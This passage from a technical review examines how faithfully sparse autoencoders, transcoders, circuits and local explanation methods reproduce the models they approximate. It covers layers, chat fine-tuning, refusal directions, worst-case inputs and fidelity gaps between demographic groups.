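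In the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, token identity predicted the SAE's reconstruction error better than the activation did, which fits a part of the network that mostly processes tokens one at a time. In later layers, token identity was a significantly worse predictor than the activation. The same word must therefore be easy to reconstruct in some contexts and hard in others, so grouping tokens by frequency alone would miss much of the variation. The activation's length and the model's own loss on the token were also much weaker predictors than the activation, so the model's loss is a poor guide to where the SAE's reconstruction is worst.

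Engels and colleagues split each error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers they studied most closely, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had less linear error, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Choosing active features more carefully from the same dictionary lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If these trends continue, widening the dictionary will have limited benefits on text where most of the error is nonlinear.

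### SAEs for base models on chat models

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further on instructions and conversations. If the base model's SAEs still work on the chat model, researchers don't need to train a new set. *Gemma Scope* tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B by comparing base-model SAEs with SAEs trained on the chat model itself. On 1,024 responses that the chat model had written, the base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did. The difference was larger when measured by FVU.

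The Gemma Scope team hypothesizes that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new chat features that have little effect on the next token. An SAE without those new features would reconstruct the activations less well, which would raise FVU, but the model would predict the next token almost as well from the SAE's reconstructions. The extra errors would lie in directions that later layers hardly use.

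Delta loss is unusually informative on the model's responses because the team sampled them at temperature 1. Each token therefore followed the model's own probabilities, so average delta loss equals KL. Oddly, splicing in a base-model SAE in some cases lowered the chat model's loss on users' messages, which the model didn't write. The team's explanation is that fine-tuning trains the model to write good responses, so it has no particular reason to be good at predicting what users will type. The lower loss still counts against fidelity because it means the SAE changed the model's predictions.

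*Llama Scope* reports a similar test on 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats between people and AI systems. The test applied 64 residual-stream SAEs for the Llama 3.1 8B base model to its chat version. Only the two SAEs at the final layer did much worse on the chat model than on the base model. For one of the wider SAEs at layer 15, delta loss was 0.162 nats on the base model and 0.090 on the chat model, with the same number of active features.

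He et al. warn that the lower figure doesn't mean the SAE suits the chat model better, since predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors. Both the model and the text changed between the two measurements, so we can't attribute the difference to either. The test measured delta loss and sparsity but not FVU, the metric on which Gemma's base-model SAEs looked worse. Neither set of results shows that base-model SAEs capture the behaviours that fine-tuning adds, such as refusing harmful requests.

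### The effect of training text on refusal

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied refusals in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model. They trained two SAEs on the same layer with the same settings, using 400 million tokens for each. They trained one on the Pile, with every document formatted as a user message, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They tested both SAEs on both kinds of text.

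| Training text | Test text | Active features | Delta loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.390 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.502 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 97.1% | 80.8% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 93.7% | 74.2% |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it had trained on, and used fewer features there. On chat text, the Pile SAE's delta loss was 29% higher than the chat SAE's. The gap was larger on the Pile, where the chat SAE's delta loss was more than twice the Pile SAE's, perhaps because conversations cover less of the Pile's variety than the Pile covers of theirs. These are averages over only 20 stretches of 2,048 tokens, with one SAE per dataset, so the exact ratios could easily change.

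Going by loss recovered, the Pile SAE is only about one percentage point worse on chat text, which might seem good enough for studying a chatbot. It did much worse on refusal. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations, which researchers can estimate by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

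$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Kissane and colleagues calculated the same difference from the SAEs' reconstructions. The chat SAE's version was much closer to the true direction than the Pile SAE's. When they rebuilt the direction from a limited number of features, they needed more than 32 from the Pile SAE to do better than one from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most important feature for this responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's top three features included one that often responded at the end of the assistant's replies and one that responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

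An SAE can fail on refusal this badly and still have good average scores because the refusal direction may account for very little of the variance. Suppose the activations have a variance of 2,500 around their mean, and the averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by a vector of length 10. An SAE that reconstructs everything except this difference would move both averages to their midpoint, with a squared error of 25. Its FVU would be only 1%, but the refusal direction would be missing from its reconstructions.

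Kissane and colleagues suspect that the Pile SAE lacks a clear refusal feature because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile. The SAE has about 33,000 features, and using one for such a rare concept would do little to lower the training loss. SAEs favour common tokens for the same reason. Text that mentions harm is more common than harmful instructions, and the Pile SAE did have a feature that seemed to represent harm in general, which responded to words such as "bomb".

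To find out whether the text or the model mattered more, they also trained SAEs on the Qwen base model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. This fits the Gemma Scope team's idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features. It also shows a limit of the Gemma test. Even the SAEs for Gemma's chat model were trained on pretraining documents with chat formatting, so their similarity to the base-model SAEs is little evidence of how much real conversations would have helped.

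The Qwen experiments also complicate He and colleagues' explanation that predicting chat text is less sensitive to errors. When each SAE was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, delta loss in the base model was lower for chat (0.159) than for the Pile (0.274), which fits that explanation. In the chat model, however, delta loss was higher for chat (0.390) than for the Pile (0.280).

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a further test of whether SAEs capture harmful requests. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They kept some kinds of jailbreak out of the training data to test whether the classifiers generalized. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did worse than linear probes on the original activations, but the SAE features helped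 the team spot misleading patterns in its data. Removing those patterns probably also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on them.

The researchers concluded that their SAEs hadn't found the concepts needed for this task, though they acknowledged that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have performed best. He thought the experiment tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it relies on a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs missed concepts.

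Neither side's argument shows that the SAEs reconstruct jailbreak prompts badly. A reconstruction uses every active feature, so it could preserve the information about harmful intent even if no small group of features does. The failure of a small group to capture that information is therefore evidence about the features rather than about fidelity. The same applies to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which tested whether features in Gemma 2 SAEs could identify questions the model can answer. Probes on the residual stream did better than SAE features within each domain, and the features varied in how well they transferred to new domains.

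### Misspelled and unfamiliar text

Researchers testing a large model on unfamiliar text can rarely be sure what it saw in training. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small GPT-2 model and its SAEs on simple children's stories that should contain no typos. They then misspelled a growing share of the words, with one typo per word. The model read text one letter at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text was split into tokens.

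The number of different features active over a passage rose almost in a straight line with the number of typos. When every word had a typo, the sixth-layer SAE used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. Suresh and colleagues combined feature activity with reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

$s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training text, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in training. Rarer features get more weight. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1% of training tokens has a weight of about 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero. The average score rose about 8%, from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos.

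The rise shows that misspelled text is unusual for the SAE, but not how much fidelity the SAE loses. The score adds feature activity and reconstruction error, and the increase could come mostly from feature activity. The score also doesn't measure how much the model's output would change with the SAE spliced in. It had almost no correlation with the entropy of the model's predictions (less than 0.09 in either direction) when a fifth of the words had typos. As in Engels and colleagues' results, text that is unusual for the SAE isn't necessarily difficult for the model.

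Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model itself uses on unfamiliar text. The SAE might instead be representing unfamiliar activations incorrectly, as the GPT-2 SAE did with position vectors beyond its training length. Splicing in the SAE on clean and misspelled versions of the same passages and comparing the KL would help distinguish the two explanations. If KL rose sharply with typos, the extra features would be a poor guide to what the model is doing.

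They also tested a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same chat collection as Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE. Typos in exam questions again activated more features, and the model's own accuracy fell. This evidence is weaker than that from the small experiment because a typo can split a word into more tokens, which gives more features a chance to activate.

Their best evidence that the features reflect something in the model comes from jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks activated more features at the last token than unsuccessful ones. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to move its feature strengths on successful jailbreaks towards the average for unsuccessful ones. About 90% of the held-out jailbreaks that had worked before now failed, while the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions hardly changed. The features therefore carry information related to refusal, but this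 doesn't require an accurate surrogate. An SAE that reconstructs jailbreak prompts poorly could still guide this training, as long as its features differ reliably between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers.

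## Fidelity by task and on the worst inputs

People usually study a surrogate to understand how the original does a task, and on many tasks a single token decides whether the answer is right. Published figures for agreement on such tokens differ widely. The replacement model built with Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer research model gave the same top token as the original on about 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports 98.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a transcoder at every layer. The two tests used very different prompts, and the surrogate may also have had much more help in the second.

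### Half of the prompts, or nearly all

Ameisen and colleagues took short stretches of text at random from the Pile, excluding its books. They kept a prompt only if the original model predicted the next token correctly and gave it a probability below 80%. The second condition removes tokens that are too easy to be interesting. One prompt they kept, from a description of an optical fibre, ends with "optically", and the next word is "coupled".

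The original model is right on all of these prompts, so the replacement model can match it only by also being right. The 50% agreement is therefore also the replacement model's accuracy on these prompts, and it doesn't show whether the replacement model reproduces the original's mistakes.

The figure for ordinary text could be higher or lower. The filter removes the easiest tokens to match, but also those the original gets wrong, where its top two choices are often close. Suppose the replacement model agrees on 95% of the tokens that the original predicts correctly with high confidence, 50% of those it predicts correctly with less confidence, and 40% of those it gets wrong. If these groups make up 25%, 25% and 50% of a text, overall agreement is 56%. On a harder text where they make up 10%, 20% and 70%, it is 47.5%.

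Agreement rose as CLT size increased from 300,000 to 10 million features. CLTs also did better than per-layer transcoders. But the largest CLTs did slightly worse on the disturbance test described earlier, at least when an early feature was disturbed. A larger CLT can therefore match more of the original model's outputs without computing them in a more similar way.

The 98.7% comes from a study of AI agents that keep notes between conversations. In the Write stage, the agent extracts facts from a conversation. In the Manage stage, it decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored memory, and in the Read stage, it answers a question from what it has stored. The researchers gave each stage its own prompt template of 45 to 65 tokens, which ends just before the key word of the output. After the Manage prompt, for example, the model should write ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. They checked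 fidelity on 50 prompts per stage for each of four model sizes.

The table gives their results. The last three columns show the effect of the traced features in each stage. The effect is how much more the probability of the model's answer changes when the researchers switch off the ten main features than when they switch off ten random ones from the same layers.

| Model size | Top-1 agreement | KL | Write effect | Manage effect | Read effect |
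|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

The agreement and KL figures are averages over the three stages. With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% agreement means two disagreements and 97.3% means four, so the model sizes differ by only two disagreements. The averages could also hide a weaker stage. If all four disagreements at 4B came from Write, agreement on that stage would be 92%.

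A bigger uncertainty is whether the replacement models included error terms. A local replacement model, which has error terms and frozen attention, matches the original exactly by construction. The researchers used error terms and frozen attention when they traced circuits, but they don't say whether they used either in the fidelity check. The KL values are small enough to make error terms a real possibility. Delisle and Tan's SAEs raised the loss by at least 0.08 nats when they replaced the activations at a single layer, while these transcoders replace the MLPs in 28 to 40 layers. If the error terms were present, the few remaining disagreements could be rounding errors, since the models ran in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Very easy prompts could also produce such low KL values.

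The answer affects the study's main finding, that small models learn to sort memories before they can reliably extract or use them. The researchers conclude this because only the Manage features have a detectable effect at 0.6B. They cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason for the missing Write and Read effects, which is reasonable if that figure was measured without error terms. Otherwise, the error terms might contain most of what the model does in those two stages, and switching off features would then change little even if the model's own mechanism worked well. Repeating the check without error terms and reporting each stage separately would settle this.

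Frozen attention would make the Read stage especially easy to match, because the answer is already in the prompt and much of the model's work is finding it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case, a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt" and predicts "Sally". Their graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it, because their method takes the attention patterns as given. A surrogate that receives the original's attention patterns doesn't have to compute where to attend.

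A surrogate can also score high on the Manage prompts by guessing. If the original model answers NONE on 70% of them, a surrogate that always answers NONE agrees 70% of the time. Always predicting the same token would score much lower on random text from the Pile. A useful baseline for any task is therefore the agreement that remains when each MLP output is replaced by its average over the task's prompts.

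### Easy and hard predictions

Difficulty can raise or lower agreement even when the surrogate's errors stay the same size. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If its first choice has probability $p_1$ and its second has $p_2$, the gap between their logits is

$$m = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

Let $m$ be the difference in log probability between the original's top two tokens, and suppose the surrogate adds a normally distributed error to it with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The second choice overtakes the first with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $s$ is 1, the surrogate would agree with the original on 99.8% of prompts where the original gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, but on only 57% of prompts where it gives them 0.30 and 0.25.

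KL depends on difficulty too. With two possible tokens, one of which has probability $p$, a small error $\delta$ in the gap gives

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2.$$

This is about 25 times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$. A low KL on a task may therefore mean only that the original model puts high probability on its answers.

Difficulty is better measured here by the original model's uncertainty than by its loss on the correct answer. Uncertainty can be measured by the gap between the model's top two tokens or by the entropy of its prediction. If a model is 95% sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney, its loss on "Canberra" is high, but a surrogate can easily match the prediction. These mistakes are still worth including in a test, because a surrogate that answers correctly has failed to copy the original.

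To compare tasks fairly, we can sort the prompts into bins by the original's uncertainty, measure agreement in each bin, and average the bins with the same weights for every task:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_b w_b\,A_b.$$

Suppose 80% of a set of addition prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and a surrogate agrees with the original on 98% of the easy prompts and 50% of the hard ones. Its overall agreement is 88.4%. On a set of recall prompts, 30% are easy and 70% are hard, and agreement is 99% on the easy prompts and 60% on the hard ones, or 71.7% overall. The surrogate does worse on addition at both levels of difficulty, but its overall agreement is higher there because more of the addition prompts are easy. With equal weights for easy and hard prompts, agreement is 74% on addition and 79.5% on recall.

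Applying Ameisen and colleagues' filter to each task separately would be a rough way to do this, but a limit of 80% still leaves a wide range within which two tasks could differ a lot. Some tasks may also have almost no prompts in the same bins. If the original model predicts every sum with near certainty and every line of a poem with low confidence, we can't use the data to separate the effect of the task from that of difficulty.

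Two tasks can differ in complexity even when the model is equally uncertain on both. For example, a model can assign 95% probability to its answer both when naming a capital city and when adding two large numbers, even if the addition takes many more steps. If a surrogate then does worse on the addition, that is a real difference between the tasks, and adjusting for uncertainty correctly leaves it in.

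### Scores on whole tasks

One set of tests on GPT-2 small compares answer accuracy with average loss. The 2024 study of public SAEs at positions beyond the training length also tested them on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must predict a passage's last word. Without an SAE, GPT-2 small got 26.6% right. The researchers then replaced the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time.

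Replacing an early layer hardly affected accuracy, while replacing a late one reduced it considerably. Ranking the layers by average loss gave a slightly different order. For example, replacing layer 10 and replacing layer 11 led to about the same loss, but accuracy was lower with layer 11 replaced. The order also differed on web text, where replacing layer 11 did slightly less damage than replacing layer 10.

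The average loss was even less informative about individual passages. The researchers sorted the passages into four groups, according to whether GPT-2 was right with the SAE and without it. The rise in loss had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, and so did the reconstruction error. This makes sense if the average covers the whole passage, because serious damage to the prediction of the last word would barely change it, as with the answers to the maths questions.

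The probability of the right answer is an imperfect measure too. On some passages, the SAE lowered this probability but still corrected a wrong prediction, because it lowered the probability of the wrong word even more. For example, if the right word falls from 0.20 to 0.18 while the wrong word falls from 0.25 to 0.15, the right word becomes the top prediction.

The researchers found no strong tendency for SAEs at every layer to do worse on the same passages. On a given passage, an SAE at one layer might make the right answer less likely while an SAE at another makes it more likely. In the single-token experiment on GPT-2, by contrast, tokens with unusually large damage at one layer tended to have it at others. That experiment measured KL, under which any change counts as damage. Here, increases and decreases in the answer's probability have opposite signs, so a passage could be hard for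 every SAE without the probability consistently rising or falling.

The result was the opposite on the Children's Book Test, which gives the model 20 sentences from a story and then a sentence with a missing word. GPT-2 got 41.9% of 1,000 questions right. With an SAE at an early layer, it got almost none right. With one at a later layer, it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. Length probably explains most of the reversal, because the prompts are much longer than the 128 tokens the SAEs had trained on, and early layers fail most at late positions. The layer that is safest to replace on LAMBADA may therefore be the worst on another reading task.

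Accuracy also misses many changes in the model's output. GPT-2 is wrong on 734 of the 1,000 LAMBADA passages, and replacing one wrong word with another doesn't affect accuracy, whereas agreement would count every such change.

Which surrogate looks better can also depend on the task. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on ESM2-8M, a six-layer model that takes proteins as sequences of amino acids. One task was to recognize a protein's family, and the other was to predict how well mutated versions of a protein would work, using data from 12 laboratory experiments. For each task, the researchers trained a small classifier or predictor on the original model's last MLP output, then gave it the surrogate's version of that output.

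| Task and score | Original | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

F1 combines the share of family members that the classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The CLT is far ahead of the per-layer transcoders on families, but the two are almost level on mutations. Relative to the original model's score, the CLT does better on families (89%) than on mutations (82%), while the per-layer transcoders do better on mutations (76%) than on families (54%).

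These percentages compare raw F1 scores without correcting for chance. If half the test proteins belonged to a family, a classifier that labeled every protein a member would have an F1 of 0.67, or 73% of the original's. The standard deviation of F1 across families was 0.10 for the original and 0.19 for the CLT, so the CLT must have done much worse on some families than its average of 0.82 suggests.

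As with the memory prompts, the results depend on how the researchers built the replacement. Tsui and colleagues replaced the MLPs but kept the outputs of the attention heads at their original values. When they let the errors pass through attention as well, performance fell substantially. The figures in the table therefore describe how well the CLT does when the attention outputs at every layer come from the original model.

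Tasks with long answers need a stricter test, because each token a model generates becomes part of the input for later tokens. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original on 98.7% of tokens, and the disagreements are independent. The chance that it generates the same 200-token solution is $0.987^{200}$, or about 7%, and the first difference comes at about token 77 on average. Many differences would be harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but a changed digit could alter everything that follows. For multi-step reasoning, it helps to report both token agreement on the original's text and the share of problems on which the surrogate reaches the same final answer as the original, right or wrong.

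### The worst inputs

An average over one narrow task can still hide failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures in three well-known circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that is supposed to explain how the model does one task. It is the original network with most connections disabled and, unlike a transcoder, has no newly trained parts, so it can omit part of the original's method but can't learn a different one.

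Two of the circuits are from GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt describes two people going somewhere and one of them giving something away, and the model has to name the other person. In greater-than, the prompt gives the year an event started, such as 1694, and the first two digits of the year it ended, and the model has to complete the end year so that it is later than the start year. The third circuit is from a four-layer attention-only model, which has to name the next undescribed parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

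To run a circuit on an input $x$, the researchers used resample ablation, which also requires running the original model on a second input $\tilde{x}$ from the same template, called the patch input. Wherever component $X$ sends its output to component $Y$ through a connection outside the circuit, they replaced $X(x)$ with $X(\tilde{x})$ in $Y$'s input. Connections in the circuit then carry information about the real input, and all the others carry information about the patch input. If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, the patch input shouldn't affect the answer.

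The researchers measured KL between the original model and the circuit on a million pairs of inputs under each of two conditions. In the matched condition, the patch input differed from the real input only in the details that the circuit's discoverers had varied. In IOI, for example, the names changed but the place and the object stayed the same. In the unmatched condition, any patch input could be paired with any real input.

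| Circuit | Patch inputs | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | Unmatched | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Unmatched | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | Unmatched | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

With matched inputs, the IOI circuit's average score is fairly low, but its worst score is 15 times as high. With unmatched inputs, the worst score is less than three times the average, mainly because the average is much higher. The average is therefore more misleading with matched inputs, which are the milder test.

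Which test is fairer depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. In defence of unmatched inputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the published explanation of IOI involves only names, so the place and the object shouldn't matter. But KL covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit that explains the choice between two names could rank the right name above the other and still have a high KL because it gives too much probability to words like "them".

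The unmatched scores also need caution. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit and the model have the same listed top token, yet KL is above 13. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit must give its top token a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is nearly certain of that same token, KL can hardly be more than ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Either those scores or the listed predictions must be wrong. The matched examples don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of how the circuits fail.

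In all ten matched failures listed for IOI, the circuit predicts the giver's name instead of the recipient's. For example, when Alicia and Steven are at the hospital and Steven gives someone a kiss, the model predicts "Alicia" and the circuit predicts "Steven". The circuit is supposed to contain the mechanism that stops the model from repeating the giver's name, so it fails at a central part of what it is meant to explain.

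Eight of the ten failures also involve a romantic object (a kiss in four, a necklace in three and a ring in one). The dataset has eight objects, and the others include a bone, a computer and a snack. If the object made no difference, the chance of at least eight of ten failures involving a kiss, necklace or ring would be less than 1%. That calculation assumes the three objects were grouped before the failures were known, but they were grouped afterwards. Still, the researchers also found especially high KL for "kiss" and "necklace" when they grouped all the unmatched pairs by object. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Names may matter too, since Rachel is the giver in four of the ten failures.

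The docstring circuit had a different weakness. Seven of its ten worst unmatched pairs shared one patch input, a function with a parameter called `file`. For these pairs, the circuit usually predicted "file" even though that name didn't appear in the real input. Information evidently reached the output through connections outside the circuit. A pair can therefore score high because of an unusual patch input or a difficult real input. Averaging over many patch inputs for each real input would separate these causes. The researchers couldn't confirm any clear pattern in the real inputs that made this circuit fail.

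The greater-than circuit held up best. Even on its ten worst matched pairs, its top predictions were all later years, as they should be. But after "from the year 1520 to 15", the model's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The circuit explains why the predicted year is later but not why round numbers get more probability. With unmatched inputs, it did worst when the real year was late in the century and the patch year was early. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five years allowed after 94, and the circuit over the 98 allowed after 01, KL would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. That explains which pairs are worst, though not the full KL of 5.31.

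Methods for finding circuits can make failures on rare inputs more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers looking for a circuit for a whole task usually average each connection's importance over many prompts to reduce noise. A connection that changes the answer's probability by 0.02 on every prompt has an average importance of 0.02, while one that changes it by 0.50 on 2% of prompts has an average of only 0.01. A threshold of 0.015 keeps the first and removes the second, even though the second is essential on those 2% of prompts. Training a transcoder to reduce its average error similarly favours frequent inputs.

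Finding rare failures takes more prompts than a typical fidelity check contains. If a surrogate fails on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure among $n$ independent inputs is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a surrogate fails on 1% of inputs, 50 random prompts have a 39% chance of including a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 prompts, or 2,995 if the surrogate fails on only 0.1% of inputs. Estimating how bad the worst 1% are takes more prompts. To do this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose sorting the scores and using one from slightly above the desired percentile as an upper limit. With 1,049 independent samples, the score at the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Their million unmatched pairs combine only 1,000 real inputs with 1,000 patch inputs, so they treat those pairs as 1,000 independent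 samples. They sampled the million matched pairs independently, so all of those count as independent samples.

Such guarantees apply only to inputs like those in the sample. For these tests, the researchers drew every IOI prompt from a few templates with eight objects, and they expect the circuits to do worse on other prompts. They also sampled inputs at random and kept the worst, without searching for harder ones. A search that starts from the worst known prompts and changes one word at a time might find larger failures. It would work just as well on a transcoder, which needs no patch inputs.

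## Fidelity across groups of people

The most detailed measurements of fidelity by group come from models that make predictions about people from tables of data such as age, education and test results. The tables also record each person's sex or race, so researchers can group people without guessing. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used four such datasets, with models predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a law student passes the bar exam, whether an intensive-care patient dies, and whether a defendant reoffends. The paper split the income and intensive-care data by sex and the other two by race, with five groups in the law-school data.

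For each dataset, they trained two original models, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) and a small neural network. They withheld the group labels from every model and built four kinds of surrogate. LIME and SHAP are local methods, which fit a new linear model for each prediction. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a person's record, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. SHAP splits a prediction into contributions from each feature that add up to it. The other two are global, so one model imitates the original for everybody. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature, and a sparse decision tree sorts people with a short series of yes-or-no questions.

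Balagopalan and colleagues define two fidelity gaps. If $F$ is the surrogate's fidelity over everyone, $F_j$ its fidelity in group $j$, and $G$ the number of groups, then

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{k<j} |F_k - F_j|.$$

The maximum gap, $\Delta$, is how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below overall fidelity. The mean gap, $\Delta^{\text{group}}$, is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. Fidelity can be either accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of people for whom the surrogate and the original give the same answer. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate scores a random person the original classes as positive above a random person the original classes as negative.

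For the law-school neural network, the GAM's AUROC fidelity is 93.2% overall and 84.7% for the racial group with the lowest fidelity, a gap of 8.5 points. The mean gap between groups is 5.2 points.

With two groups and accuracy as the metric, the maximum gap equals the mean gap times the better-served group's share of the people. When LIME explains the income network, the maximum gap is 6.9 points and the mean gap is 20.6. The better-served group must therefore be about a third of the test set, so the worse-served group is the majority, in this case men. The majority also had the lowest fidelity in 7 of the 16 combinations of dataset, original model and global surrogate. The maximum gap understates such cases because a larger group's fidelity counts for more of the overall score.

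The table gives the maximum accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Original | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Income | Neural network | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law school | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Law school | Neural network | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Intensive care | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
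| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps for global surrogates run from 0 to 13.5 points, but none exceeds 1.5 outside the law-school data. That dataset has five groups and only about 2,000 people in the test set, so sampling error in the smallest groups may have inflated the maximum. The five repeated runs don't rule this out. The logistic regressions scored the same in every run to one decimal place, which suggests all five used the same test set.

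SHAP's gaps were exactly zero when it used all the features, because its contributions add up to the original's prediction by construction. A local replacement model's error terms guarantee a match in the same way, so the match is not very informative in either case. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable, gaps appeared and grew. Using fewer features also widened LIME's gaps. Small decision trees sometimes had larger gaps too, but the pattern was less regular.

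The fidelity gap between groups can also depend on the metric. A decision tree that imitates the intensive-care logistic regression has an accuracy gap of 1.2 points between men and women, but an AUROC gap of 8.1 points. The regression predicts survival for about 96% of patients, so a surrogate can agree with it most of the time without ranking patients by risk the same way.

### Possible causes

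A surrogate can be less faithful for a group with few training examples, because training to reduce average error favours common cases, as it does with common tokens. The original model may also have a more complicated decision boundary for one group. A linear surrogate could then copy the boundary well where it is straight and badly where it curves. Finally, the features may be less informative about some people than others. Job history might predict loan repayment well for people with steady careers, while for people with long breaks the original has to rely on combinations of other features, which a simple surrogate would miss.

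Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether unequal group sizes explain the fidelity gaps between groups. They duplicated records from smaller groups in the decision trees' training data until all groups were the same size. This didn't reliably reduce the gaps, so unequal group sizes can't be the whole explanation.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested causes more directly, using LIME and 20,000 simulated people. When the disadvantaged group's share of the original model's training data rose from 5% to 50%, the fidelity gap for a neural network without group labels stayed at 0.19 points. LIME generates its own examples around each person, so a group's size affects the explanation mainly by changing the original model. The result is therefore weak evidence about global surrogates or sparse autoencoders, which learn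 from a fixed sample.

The gap did depend on which members of the group were missing. Mhasawade and colleagues removed members with low values of one feature from the training data, until the remaining values covered only 20% of the range in the test data. The gap rose from 0.18 to 0.84 points, or to 4.46 if the network also received the group label.

The largest gaps appeared when a feature's relationship to the outcome differed between the groups. As that difference went from moderate to high, the gap rose from 1.5 to 5.9 points in one neural-network setup and from 3.7 to 27.6 points in another. The setups differed in whether the network received the group label. For logistic regression, the gap never exceeded 0.6 points, as expected when a linear surrogate copies a linear model.

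This supports the idea that the boundary matters, but neither study made the boundary more complicated for one group while leaving it unchanged for the other. How well the surrogate's shape matches the original's may matter more than complexity. In the intensive-care data, the decision tree's AUROC gap was 8.1 points when it copied the logistic regression and 3.0 when it copied the neural network. A tree can only approximate a slanted straight line with a series of steps, so the simpler original isn't necessarily easier for it to copy.

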